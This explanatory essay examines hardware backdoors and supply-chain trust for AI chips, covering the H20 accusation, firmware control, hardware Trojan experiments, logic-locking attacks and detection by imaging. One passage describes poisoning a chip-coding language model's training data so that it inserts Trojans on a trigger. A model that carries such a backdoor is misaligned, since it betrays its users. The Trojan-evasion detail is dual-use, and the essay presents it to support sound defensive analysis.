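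The CAC's statement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), includes no test result, describes no flaw and names no expert. Its central claim is also unclear. In Geopolitechs' translation, the technologies *for* NVIDIA's chips are mature, which might mean only that the company could add them, while the version quoted by TRT World (2025) says the chips *have* them.

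American politicians had given the regulator good reason to ask. Earlier that year, Foster told Reuters that NVIDIA's chips already contained much of the technology needed to track them, and independent experts agreed that the technology was readily available. Foster also wanted rules to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. None of this shows that the H20 had a working tracker or kill switch.

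An NVIDIA spokesperson denied the charge the same day, telling the Chinese newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily that the company's chips have no backdoors and give nobody a way to access or control them remotely.

A summons is not a penalty under Chinese law, and according to Geopolitechs, the fines that might follow reach only 500,000 yuan (about $70,000). A formal cybersecurity review would have been a much bigger threat. After the American memory maker Micron failed one in May 2023, some operators of critical infrastructure had to remove its products, and many private companies became wary of them.

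### Why China limits its purchases

Bloomberg reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials were urging companies to avoid the H20, particularly for government work. They have been cautious about the faster H200 too. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* reports that ByteDance and Tencent took the first deliveries only in August 2026. By November, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to two people cited in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

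Security is the motive officials state most openly. Ten days before the summons, China's Ministry of State Security warned that foreign chips might contain deliberate backdoors and suggested domestic ones for sensitive posts. But fear of spying doesn't explain the later policy very well. CNA cites a July report that companies could get limited numbers of H200s for training, probably fewer than 200,000 in all, while Beijing wanted them to favour Chinese chips for inference, the work of running finished models. Even a small number of chips that leaked secrets would be dangerous. Quotas offer more protection against a kill switch or a sudden export ban, because services running on Chinese chips would keep working.

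The quotas also suit China's industrial policy. Beijing has restricted H200 imports while encouraging technology companies to buy domestic processors, according to Financial Express's *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Letting in some H200s for training gives Chinese developers a chip that domestic suppliers can't yet match, and leaves much of the remaining demand to those suppliers.

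The public evidence that Beijing raised its security complaint to win a concession is only circumstantial. The H20 summons came during trade talks, and the action against Micron had led to direct discussions with the US commerce secretary. Chinese distrust of the H20 had also grown after Bessent and Lutnick publicly described it as an outdated chip whose sale could hold back Huawei. China's commerce ministry denied having asked for the chip. Beijing therefore had reasons not to look eager for it.

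Worry about depending on American suppliers probably explains the pattern best. Washington had already banned the H20 once without needing a backdoor.

### Why a denial can't settle the matter

NVIDIA may well be telling the truth, but no outsider can confirm it. A test shows only how a chip responds to the inputs that someone tries. Suppose a hidden function starts when the chip receives one particular number, 128 bits long. The number of possibilities is

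2^128 ≈ 3.4 × 10^38

A tester making a billion attempts a second would need about 10^22 years to try them all. Direct inspection can reveal some hidden circuits, but it can't rule them out in every chip of a model that has tens of billions of transistors.

Testing could confirm the accusation by finding a backdoor, but it could never rule one out. Chinese laboratories have been able to examine H20s since 2024, and officials do not appear to have published any finding. This counts slightly in NVIDIA's favour, but a security agency that found a backdoor might quietly study it rather than announce it.

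NVIDIA's denial is weak evidence, because a company that had installed a backdoor would say the same thing. Its managers can also vouch only for what they know, and an engineer or a supplier of one block of the design might have added a backdoor without telling them.

Owners can still protect themselves without settling the question. A data centre can keep its GPUs off the internet and monitor the traffic around them, since a remote command has to reach the chip and stolen data has to leave it. This is inconvenient, and it wouldn't stop a hidden function that starts on a set date or when the chip processes certain data.

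### What NVIDIA can already do through updates

NVIDIA openly has one kind of power over chips it has already sold, because it holds the key that signs their firmware. A firmware update could in principle slow a chip down, block certain work or make the chip report information about its surroundings. The key is also the sort of single point of failure that NVIDIA warns about in its statement, because a thief who copied it could sign harmful firmware.

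NVIDIA has limited what owners can do with its chips before. In early 2021 it designed a gaming card, the RTX 3060, to run at about half speed when it detected that the owner was mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The chip, its firmware and the driver software enforced the limit together. The limit wasn't a backdoor, because NVIDIA announced it in advance, but it still gave the company some control over how owners used the card. NVIDIA soon broke the limit by accidentally releasing a driver without it.

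Several things limit this power. Data-centre operators normally choose when to install firmware, and an update can't reach a disconnected machine unless someone carries it there. Firmware also can't add missing hardware, such as a satellite-navigation receiver. If NVIDIA sent a harmful update to thousands of customers, one of them might notice, although NVIDIA could send a harmful version to a single target instead. The strongest restraint is probably that NVIDIA would lose a great deal of business if it were discovered, but a government order could override that restraint.

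In its statement, NVIDIA defends software updates made "with the user's knowledge and consent". But if a security repair and an unwanted change come in the same file, the user can't accept the repair without also accepting the change, which weakens that consent.

### Is checking a location a form of control?

Supporters of the Chip Security Act say NVIDIA is objecting to something the bill doesn't require. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, argues that confirming a chip is still within a 50-mile radius creates neither a backdoor nor a kill switch. Companies would hold the data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Operators already record each GPU's temperature and power use, which can reveal more about their work than a chip's location would. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear*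 (2026) also notes that the act would show where chips are without letting anyone disable them.

This seems right about location checks themselves. A government that learned of a smuggled chip could punish the owner or cut off future supplies, but the chip would keep working. Owners would still lose some privacy, which matters to anyone who thinks only the owner should be able to monitor a chip.

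But the bill might go beyond location. CSIS explains that the Commerce and Defense departments would then study further mechanisms, including ways to throttle a chip's performance, and could require them within two years. ITI objects that a later version also mentions "workload verification methods", which would presumably check what a chip is being used for. According to Eastland, the bill changed little before it was added to the defence package, so these provisions may have survived.

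NVIDIA has become less strict about this principle. In 2025 it defended "optional software features, controlled by the user", but on 30 November 2026 it announced that non-US neoclouds, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, though they would still run it themselves. The tool lets them verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, and it already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*.

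Foster wants to go further and plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU. The chip would have to verify the licence before it could connect. Whoever issued the licences could then disable a chip by withholding one, much as a kill switch would.

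## Fourth view: no supplier should be trusted without evidence

Someone who buys a chip made in Arizona, or from a company that promises no backdoors, is still relying on the supplier's word about what is inside it. Many security engineers and defence researchers think nationality, reputation and contracts are weak grounds for trust, because even a loyal company can employ a disloyal engineer or use a corrupted tool. They want evidence about the chip itself, which could come from inspecting it, from measurements during manufacture, or from a design that limits the harm a dishonest factory could do.

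### Thompson's compiler

The classic argument for this view, Thompson's *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), is about software. Thompson described how he corrupted a compiler, the program that translates source code written by people into instructions a machine can run. Whenever his compiler translated the login program of the Unix operating system, it added a secret password that let him log in as any user. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed this, so he added a second trick. When the compiler translated a new version of itself, it inserted both tricks into that version. Thompson could then delete them from the source code, and every later compiler built this way would still contain them.

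His moral was "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He added that such tricks become harder to find at lower levels, and that one in a processor's microcode (its built-in instructions) would be almost impossible to detect.

Chip design has the same weakness. A corrupted design tool could add a circuit to every chip designed with it, and engineers who reviewed the original code would find nothing wrong.

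The computer scientist David A. Wheeler developed a partial answer for software in the 2000s. He used a second, unrelated compiler to translate the suspect compiler's source code, then used the result to translate the same source again. If the suspect compiler has not been corrupted, the final product should match it bit for bit. An attacker could avoid detection only by corrupting both compilers in compatible ways. Chip designers do something similar when they check one firm's tool with another's, but this method cannot check manufacturing, because two foundries cannot make identical dies from one layout and chips are harder to compare than files.

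Thompson suggested in his subtitle that trusting the people who wrote the software might be more important. The US defence department started from much the same idea.

### Trusting people

The American military once had great power over chipmakers. The defence department and NASA bought almost all the integrated circuits sold in the first four years of production, according to *American Affairs*. By 2005, defence accounted for only 1 to 2 per cent of world demand, according to the Defense Science Board's *High Performance Microchip Supply* (2005). The National Security Agency's (NSA) own chip plant was out of date and too expensive to keep modern.

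The board, which advises the Secretary of Defense, warned that as chip production moved abroad, an adversary could steal secret designs or insert a *hardware Trojan*, a deliberate, hidden change to a chip's circuits. It argued that neither electrical testing nor taking chips apart could reliably reveal such changes, so "trust cannot be added to integrated circuits after fabrication", which was a reason to control the factory rather than inspect the finished chips.

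The department had begun to do so in 2004 with the Trusted Foundry programme. It signed a contract of up to ten years with IBM, paying in advance for capacity that it lost if unused. Workers who needed access to sensitive chips had security clearances, and IBM kept records to account for every part. The department later began accrediting design, packaging and testing firms as well, although accreditation only let them bid for work.

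IBM then left chipmaking, handing its factories to GlobalFoundries in 2015 and paying the company $1.5 billion to take them. GlobalFoundries' main investor was an arm of the United Arab Emirates government, so the sale needed a US security review, and the department had to move its contract to the company's American branch. In 2018, GlobalFoundries stopped developing nodes below 12 nanometres. Blessing (2025), in *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025*, says that this surprised the department. The programme lost access to the leading edge through two business decisions, without any known security breach.

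### Trusting data

Circuits Assembly's *DoD Task Force Says No to Trusted Foundry* reported that a later Defense Science Board panel thought a government factory would be too expensive to be feasible and wanted access to commercial foundries that did not depend "exclusively on trust". According to the DoD Office of Inspector General, the department began moving to a method called *quantifiable assurance* in July 2020.

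The idea is to reuse data that a modern factory already collects for quality control. An unexplained delay might have given someone time to tamper with a batch of wafers, and a batch that went through different steps from those made around it should be inspected more closely. Production counts can show whether the factory made extra copies. None of this requires a separate factory or workers with security clearances.

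Congress asked for an independent review, which the Air Force's chief scientist carried out with 27 experts. Coleman (2023), in *NDAA 2023 Mandated Independent Review of USD (R&E) Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort*, summed up the difference between the two methods as trusting humans versus trusting data. The panel found that Trusted Foundry mainly kept designs secret and assumed, without checking, that the chips were unaltered. It wanted to use both methods. However, it called "quantifiable" a misnomer, because assurance can be judged from evidence but not measured.

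The panel also thought the department had been guarding the wrong stages. It rated mask and wafer production as the hardest to corrupt unnoticed, and design, packaging, testing and configuration as the riskiest. These ratings, which are expert judgements rather than measurements, nearly reverse the priorities behind Trusted Foundry.

A trial with three military designs, made by Intel and GlobalFoundries, gave mixed results. The factories already collected nearly all the data the department wanted, and reviewers found previously unnoticed vulnerabilities in the designs. But the companies delivered the data in different formats, and there was too much for people to analyse easily. Licences also restricted what suppliers could share. In a separate project for military GPS receivers, some licensed blocks were missing from the files, so the government could not fully rebuild and check the designs.

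Another problem, which better formats won't solve, is that most of the manufacturing evidence comes from the foundry. Quantifiable assurance is therefore much better protection against a rogue employee at an honest foundry than against a dishonest foundry. The employee would have trouble making every record consistent, but the foundry could falsify its own data.

### Where the policy stands in 2026

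The latest general policy is the Department of Defense's *Assured Access to Trusted Microelectronics* (2025), which renames the approach "evidence-based assurance". It tells military buyers to get custom chips from accredited suppliers "when available". They can also rely on evidence such as test results, or on another risk-based method that a senior official approves. Blessing points out that officials can still waive requirements, as they often did under Trusted Foundry because of cost or schedule.

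The NSA published more detailed guidance on 25 August 2026, in two reports on custom chips. One sorts possible attacks into 18 categories (Jamison, 2026, *NSA Issues New Guidance to Address ASIC Security Threats*). The other sets out precautions for the lowest of three levels of assurance, which covers systems whose failure would weaken the government without taking away an essential capability. The NSA's list, *DoD Microelectronics Guidance*, does not yet include reports on the two higher levels.

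Very little of this covers a leading AI chip. The 2025 policy is broad enough to apply to one, but the detailed methods are for chips that the military orders specially, and an NVIDIA GPU is a standard commercial product. Coleman's panel criticised this gap in 2023, since most chips in military systems are standard products too. According to Rambus, which sells chip-security technology, the August guidance also deals mainly with single-die packages. It largely leaves out firmware and packages with several dies, such as Rubin.

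The department is regaining access to leading-edge manufacturing for its own chip designs. In July 2026 Intel finished a programme that let defence companies make prototypes on its 18A process, which was Intel's newest when the first designs were made. ExecutiveBiz's *Intel Foundry Wraps Up RAMP-C, Turns to Secure Enclave for Defense Chips* says the next step is Secure Enclave, a $3 billion programme to make such chips in quantity. Blessing warns that the department is exposed to one company's commercial plans, as it was with IBM.

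### Hiding the design from the factory

Another approach is to give the factory too little information to tamper intelligently. In *split manufacturing*, an advanced foundry makes the transistors and the finest wiring, and a second, trusted factory adds the upper layers of wiring. The first foundry therefore doesn't know how all of the chip's billions of transistors connect. IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, began funding work on this in 2011.

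But design software tends to put connected parts close together, to keep the wires short. In 2013, Jeyavijayan Rajendran, Ozgur Sinanoglu and Ramesh Karri showed that an attacker could use this to guess 96 per cent of the missing connections correctly in their test circuits. Designers can move parts around to mislead the attacker, though this makes the chip somewhat slower and larger. For AI chips, the practical difficulties are at least as serious. TSMC would have to release half-finished wafers to another company, which would need to align its layers with TSMC's almost perfectly. Each company would also have reason to blame the other if the yield was poor.

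*Logic locking* keeps production in one factory but hides part of the circuit's function. The designer adds gates that depend on a secret key, which is loaded into the chip after manufacture. In the simplest version, each added gate passes a signal unchanged if its bit of the key is right and reverses it if not. With 128 of these gates, there are 2^128 possible keys, far too many for the foundry to try one by one.

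In 2015, Pramod Subramanyan, Sayak Ray and Sharad Malik showed that the foundry wouldn't have to try every key. Someone with the locked design and one working chip can calculate an input for which the possible keys give different outputs, run it on the working chip, and discard every key that gives a different result. If each test removed half the remaining keys, 128 tests would be enough to find a 128-bit key. The researchers tried this on 441 circuits locked by six published methods and unlocked 418.

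Designers responded with locks where each test rules out only about one key. But a chip with a wrong key must then give the right output for almost every input, so the lock hides very little. Designers have since tried to balance resisting the attack with hiding the chip's function, and researchers have broken many of the resulting schemes. The attack requires a working chip, and a chip from a secret weapon may be hard to get, but anyone with enough money can buy an NVIDIA GPU. Even an unbroken lock wouldn't prevent crude sabotage, such as making transistors that wear out early.

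The GPS project kept secrets from the factory in a simpler way, by leaving the military features out of the chip and adding them afterwards. AI chips already work somewhat like this, because TSMC never sees the models that will run on them. This protects the models during manufacture, but a Trojan in the chip could still leak them later.

### Open security components

Publishing a design has the opposite aim, since it lets outsiders look for mistakes and backdoors. AI chip designs are too valuable for their makers to publish in full, but some companies share the design of the root of trust behind a chip's security checks. In 2019, Google and the British non-profit lowRISC launched OpenTitan, a design for a separate security chip. In 2022, AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA announced Caliptra, a block that designers can build into a larger processor or GPU.

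Openness gives buyers evidence about these designs. Independent engineers can read the code, run its tests and check whether a reported flaw has been repaired. OpenTitan also lets owners sign some of the firmware with their own keys, which reduces the maker's control over the chip after sale.

None of this proves that the chip in a server matches the published code. The maker may have changed the code, and parts such as memory cells and fuses usually come from suppliers who keep their designs confidential. A factory could also alter the silicon or copy the secret keys. This is the problem Thompson described, in which a product can be compromised even if its source code is not. Someone could image a chip's layers and compare them with the layout, but that destroys the chip, and companies rarely publish layouts because they contain the foundry's confidential data.

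An open root of trust is also only a tiny part of a GPU. It could correctly report that the firmware is genuine while a Trojan elsewhere on the die leaked data. With an open design, a dishonest factory knows exactly where everything is, so openness is hard to combine with logic locking.

### Costs and commercial incentives

Critics of this view say that most buyers could never afford so much checking, and that the military is too small a customer to make a foundry cooperate. The National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) warns against requirements that would make American factories less competitive. Erwin's *Global industrial trends spell doom for defense* reported two decades ago that the remaining US chip suppliers already saw the military as an undesirable customer. The $3 billion for Secure Enclave is only about 5 per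 cent of TSMC's planned capital spending for 2026.

Nobody seems to know what the extra security would cost. Coleman's panel heard estimates from $200 million to $5 billion for securing a commercial production line for classified work, and found none credible without further analysis. Reusing existing factory data should be cheaper, though someone still has to examine it.

Critics also argue that foundries already have a commercial reason not to tamper with chips. A foundry caught sabotaging one customer's chips would lose other customers too, and TSMC's business depends on competing companies trusting it with their designs. The Defense Science Board accepted in 2005 that makers of standard chips had commercial reasons to protect them, although it thought they knew too little about how an adversary might attack. Coleman's panel went further, saying that attackers would find almost anything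 else an easier target than a leading factory's design secrets.

This is a good reason to doubt that TSMC would sabotage chips on its own initiative, but the deterrent depends on the chance of getting caught. If exposure would cost a foundry $100 billion and the chance of exposure is one in two, the expected cost is $50 billion. If the chance is one in a thousand, the expected cost is $100 million, which a government could easily pay. Commercial penalties also do little to deter a spy on the staff, who would not bear the company's losses. They are a much weaker deterrent to changing a few chips for one target than to introducing faults that affect every customer.

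Better evidence would therefore strengthen the commercial incentive by raising the chance of exposure. The big cloud companies are in a better position than the Pentagon to demand this evidence, since they buy most of the world's AI chips and some of them helped create Caliptra. They might not need much new data. When Congress ordered Coleman's review, it noted that chip designers and foundries already used these measurements for quality control and to protect their designs.

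## Could a chip be altered during production, and would anyone find out?

Researchers have manufactured processors with hidden, harmful circuits, which shows that tampering is technically possible but not that real attackers do it. There is no confirmed public case of a factory tampering with a commercial chip, but this is reassuring only if someone would have noticed. Whether anyone would notice depends on how the chip was altered and how many other chips have the same change.

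### Where a Trojan could enter

Most hardware Trojans in the research literature have a *trigger*, which waits for a rare event such as a particular sequence of data, and a *payload*, which does the harm. The payload might disable the chip, wear it out early, corrupt its results, leak a secret key or give an attacker control of the software. Corrupted results could be especially hard to recognise as sabotage in an AI chip. Some chips in large data centres already miscalculate occasionally because of ordinary defects, so operators might replace the chip without investigating further.

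Researchers also sort Trojans by the stage at which they enter. *Protocol effects on feature-based hardware-Trojan detection across Trust-Hub families* (2026) notes that an older classification of this kind, by Tehranipoor and Koushanfar, is still useful. *SenTrojan* (2026), a study of tampered sensors, also includes maintenance, when a technician could swap a component or add a small circuit. The table sorts Trojans this way for a chip like Rubin.

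| Entry point | What it would affect | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed block, or the designer's own code | Every chip of that model | Reviewing and testing the code |
| Design software | Every chip designed with it | Checking the output with another firm's tool |
| Masks | Every die printed with them | Comparing images of a chip with the layout |
| Process steps in the fab | Particular wafers | Factory records, early failures, very detailed imaging |
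| Packaging | Particular units or batches | X-rays, comparison with other units |
| Server board | Particular machines | X-rays, visual inspection |
| Firmware | One device or all of them | Comparing the code with a trusted copy |

Someone who alters a wafer usually can't know which customer will get the dies. A worker at a server factory or warehouse may see the buyer's name on the order, so an attacker with one victim in mind has good reason to tamper with the hardware late in the supply chain.

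AI models that write chip code give attackers another way to alter a chip. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026) describes how someone could plant examples in a model's training data so that the model adds a Trojan whenever a request contains a certain trigger. This is similar to Thompson's corrupted compiler, except that engineers can still read the code the model writes.

### Three experiments

King, Tucek and colleagues altered the published design of a small processor called Leon3 and ran it on a development board with Linux (*Designing and implementing malicious hardware*, 2008). After the processor received a specially prepared network message, anyone with a secret password could log in as any user. Thompson's compiler did much the same, but in this attack none of the software had been tampered with. The change added 1,341 gates (the basic units of logic), equal to 0.08 per cent of the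 processor.

Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2013), in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, looked for a change that a dishonest factory could make without adding anything. They proposed altering only the dopants, the elements that a fab implants to control how silicon conducts, while leaving every wire and transistor in its place. They used the design of the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors as an example. Such generators help to create encryption keys, which are secure only if nobody can guess them. With the change, a 128-bit output depended on only 32 unpredictable bits. That cuts the number of possibilities to

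2^32 ≈ 4.3 billion

which an ordinary computer could search. The output still passed a standard set of statistical tests for randomness. In a second example, the altered circuit gave all the right answers but revealed its secret key through its power consumption.

Becker and colleagues thought inspectors would find dopant changes extremely hard to see. A year later, *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues, 2014) showed that an electron microscope could reveal them. However, inspectors would have to photograph a deeper layer of the chip, which could take up to 16 times as many images as a layer of metal wiring.

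*A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) was the first study in which researchers openly had a tampered processor manufactured. They acted as a rogue foundry employee who has only the finished layout, and added a tiny circuit in its unused space. The trigger needed as little as one extra gate. After a rare pattern of activity, the circuit gave an ordinary program full control of the processor. It worked in all 10 chips they tested, at six temperatures from −25°C to 100°C. Five ordinary benchmark programs never set it off.

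Attackers face a trade-off between these methods, as Yang and colleagues explain. A complicated trigger is less likely to go off during tests, but it needs more circuitry, which inspectors might see. Dopant changes add no circuitry but leave little room for a clever trigger. A2 was worrying because its circuit was very small and tests were unlikely to set off its trigger.

All three teams worked with fairly small circuits that they understood. Someone at TSMC would have to work out from the shapes alone which of Rubin's billions of transistors to alter. Becker and colleagues thought this, along with learning how the customer tests its chips, was probably the main obstacle in practice. A GPU also contains many copies of the same processing block, so a change to one copy would affect only some of the GPU's work. Yang and colleagues expected similar trouble with Intel's and AMD's more complex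 processors, but thought an attack on those would be easier to carry out and harder to detect than their own.

More recent work at 7 nanometres suggests that the danger isn't limited to old processes. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest in which 23 chip designers, in four teams, tried to protect layouts against three experts inserting Trojans. Even highly optimised layouts still had some weaknesses the attackers could exploit. The contest took place entirely in software, before the manufacturing stage.

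### What electrical tests miss

Functional tests, which check a chip's answers to many inputs, find broken circuits well but can easily miss a Trojan with a rare trigger. Suppose the trigger is one particular 64-bit number, and a tester tries random values two billion times a second. On average the tester would have to wait

2^64 ÷ (2 × 10^9) ≈ 9.2 × 10^9 seconds

or about 290 years. But 100,000 chips handling random data at the same speed would set off the Trojan about once a day between them. Real data isn't random, so this is only a rough guide, but an attacker who wanted to stay hidden in a large data centre would need a much rarer trigger than one who only had to get past the factory's tests.

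Engineers can also measure *side channels*, which are physical signs of a chip's activity such as power use, heat or timing. They compare the suspect chip with a reference chip to look for differences that an extra circuit might cause. This can catch large Trojans, but normal variation hides small ones. The A2 processor used between about 17 and 24 milliwatts when running ordinary programs, with a variation of up to 3 microwatts either way. The added circuit used at most half a microwatt in simulation. A data-centre GPU uses roughly 50,000 times as much power as the A2 processor, which would make such a small circuit harder to detect, although testers can measure one region at a time.

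The comparison also requires a reference chip known to be clean. If someone altered the masks, the reference chip would have the same Trojan as all the others, and the measurements would match. Yang and colleagues concluded that the best defence against their own attack was probably to monitor the chip's behaviour while it runs.

### AI-assisted searches of the design

Engineers can check a chip design for Trojans before manufacturing, and they increasingly use AI to do so. *TrojanLoC* (2025) uses language models to turn design code into numerical descriptions, then trains other software to identify which module contains a Trojan and on which line. It also introduces a collection of more than 17,000 designs for training and testing.

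But published detection rates can be misleading. *Protocol effects on feature-based hardware-Trojan detection across Trust-Hub families* points out that Trust-Hub, a widely used public collection, contains several infected versions of the same circuits. If researchers split the data at random, versions of the same circuit can end up in both the training and test sets, and a detector may score well partly by memorizing that circuit.

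In *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs*, Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2025) created a harder test by adding Trojan-like patterns to circuits with up to tens of millions of connections. Leading models that analyse a circuit as a network failed to find them. The result doesn't show how well language models would do. Even a perfect search of the design couldn't reveal something that the foundry added later.

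### Comparing a chip with its layout

Checking the foundry's work requires examining the silicon. *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) reports the most useful public test of this method. Thorben Moos had designed four chips and had them made on processes from 90 to 28 nanometres. Nobody could insert Trojans into the finished chips, so Moos altered copies of the design files instead. The rest of the team received the chips and the altered files and had to find every difference between them without knowing what he had changed.

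Each file contained ten changes to *standard cells*, the small ready-made blocks of logic from which designers build a chip. In four places, the file showed only filler where the real chip had a logic cell, and in the other six it showed a different logic cell. In total, the files had 40 changes among 3,410,580 cells, or about one in 85,000.

The team ground and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip to expose the cells, took several thousand images with an electron microscope, and wrote software to match them with the layout. The times below are for taking the images. Running the software took another two to five hours per chip.

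| Process | Cells | Area | Imaging time | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 2.09 square mm | 34 hours | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 1.85 square mm | 23 hours | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 1.05 square mm | 53 hours | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 0.96 square mm | 36 hours | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 |

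The researchers found 37 of the 40 changes, and all three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip. Dirt caused 161 of the false alarms. On that smallest chip, a speck of dust or a hair could hide a row of cells, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. The researchers hoped that a clean room, a better microscope and improved software would catch the rest.

Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, reanalysed the same images. They combined up to 50 pictures of each type of cell to remove the noise, then compared the positions of the tiny vertical connections inside. Their method found every change that Moos had planted, including the three at 28 nanometres, which suggests the earlier misses were partly a software problem.

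But Moos had chosen the changes at random, and a skilled attacker would choose more carefully. In all four sets of cells, Dorschel and colleagues found pairs that do different things but look identical or nearly identical from the back. Most of these pairs give opposite outputs. The 28-nanometre set had five pairs with identical patterns, and the 90- and 40-nanometre sets had one each. To show why this matters, the researchers designed, but did not manufacture, a 28-nanometre processor in which exchanging just two cells removed the barrier between ordinary programs and protected memory.

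Designers can avoid the look-alike cells with almost no increase in chip size or loss of speed, but only before production. More expensive imaging that shows dopants might also distinguish some of the pairs. Dorschel and colleagues expect the problem to get worse on newer processes, although their smallest cells were a single set at 28 nanometres.

### What carries over to Rubin

The chips in the 2023 test were tiny. At the speed the team managed on the 28-nanometre chip, one microscope would need about 30,000 hours, or nearly three and a half years, to photograph a die of 800 square millimetres. Rubin has two such dies. If the details on a 3-nanometre chip are about 2.5 times as close together, the microscope would also need to capture roughly six times as many pixels, and each die would take about 20 years.

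A government could shorten the inspection by using many microscopes at once, or by starting with the parts that hold keys or control access to memory. False alarms could be a bigger problem. Suppose Rubin has 10 billion standard cells, which is only a guess because much of the chip is memory. At the 28-nanometre false-alarm rate, the software would wrongly flag about 2.5 million. Someone would have to check each one or write software that could.

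The 2023 team also looked only at the layer containing the cells. Inspectors would have to photograph the layers above it too to rule out changes in the wiring. A customer doesn't have the layout, so they could only compare one chip with another, which wouldn't reveal a change that is in both.

X-rays can show the inside of a chip in three dimensions without cutting through every layer. Synchrotrons, which are large particle accelerators, can show details as small as 4 nanometres, but few chipmakers have one nearby. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (Fonseca, Levine and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a laboratory machine at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology on a chip made on a 130-nanometre process. The team imaged about 1,200 cubic micrometres in just over 10 hours, compared with about 240 hours using their previous detector. They think two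 hours would have been enough.

However, the image covered only about 25 by 10 micrometres. At two hours per patch, scanning a die the size of Rubin's would take around 700 years. The machine could resolve details of 75 to 80 nanometres, which is far too coarse for the smallest parts of a modern chip, and the researchers had to thin the sample first. X-rays are much more practical for packages and boards. Commercial machines can typically resolve details between 300 nanometres and 1 micrometre, easily enough to find an extra component without destroying the product.

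### How many chips to open

Because electron microscopy destroys a chip, inspectors can examine only a sample. Suppose someone has altered a fraction p of a large batch, and the inspectors never miss an altered chip when they have one in front of them. A chip picked at random is clean with probability 1 − p, so n of them are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of finding at least one altered chip is therefore

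1 − (1 − p)^n

| Share of chips altered | Chance if 10 are inspected | Chance if 100 are inspected | Inspections for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| 1 in 10 | 65% | more than 99.9% | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 63% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 10% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 29,956 |

A change in the masks belongs in the first row, because every die printed with them has it. One careful inspection by any customer, competitor or government would be enough to reveal the change, and the evidence would last as long as anyone kept the chips. For years, the attacker would have to rely on nobody inspecting a chip closely enough to find it.

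A few targeted chips are much harder to find. If 10 chips in a batch of 100,000 are altered, the last row applies, although the exact number of inspections is about 25,900 because the sample is such a large part of the batch. At $30,000 per GPU, inspectors would destroy nearly $780 million worth of hardware to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one altered chip.

Random sampling is the wrong way to look for an attack aimed at one buyer. A buyer who thinks it might be a target could order some of its servers under another name and compare them with the rest. It could also X-ray every board, since an attacker who knows the buyer's name is more likely to be working at the stage when boards are assembled.

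The formula also assumes that inspections are reliable. If software misidentifies a cell as a look-alike on one chip, it will probably do the same on every other chip from the same masks, so opening a hundred more would add very little. A second method, such as imaging that shows dopants, would be more useful than a larger sample.

### Known and alleged cases

Becker and colleagues wrote in 2013 that nobody had found a "real" hardware Trojan and that all the examples came from universities. There still seems to be no known case of a foundry adding a Trojan to a commercial chip. This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because few people have the equipment to look.

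In 2012, Sergei Skorobogatov and Christopher Woods reported an undocumented way into a programmable chip from Microsemi, an American company that supplied the military. They called it a backdoor, while Microsemi described it as an internal test feature. Either way, it probably came from the chip's designer rather than from tampering at the factory.

Spies have tampered with finished products. King and colleagues mention that Soviet agents altered typewriters being shipped to the US embassy in Moscow, so that they could copy whatever the staff typed. The NSA found the alterations with X-rays in 1984. Thirty years later, documents leaked by Edward Snowden included photographs of NSA employees opening a parcel of Cisco network equipment to install implants before it reached the customer. In both cases the spies knew who would receive the product and didn't need help from a chip factory.

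The best-known allegation of hardware tampering also involves boards. In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported in *The Big Hack* that Chinese agents had placed chips about the size of a grain of rice on server boards made for Supermicro, an American company. It cited 17 unnamed sources and said the attack had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon all denied the story in detail. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt Apple's and Amazon's denials. An outside firm hired by Supermicro tested old and new boards and found no malicious hardware.

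Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a longer account in 2021, which Supermicro also rejected. The attack was technically plausible. In 2019 the security researcher Monta Elkins used about $200 of equipment to add a tiny chip to a Cisco firewall and give himself access. But if almost 30 companies had received altered boards, someone should have been able to show one, and nobody has done so publicly in eight years. A board is far easier to examine than the inside of a chip, so the missing evidence counts heavily against the story. China also offered no physical evidence for its complaint about the H20, but a flaw inside a GPU would be much harder to demonstrate.

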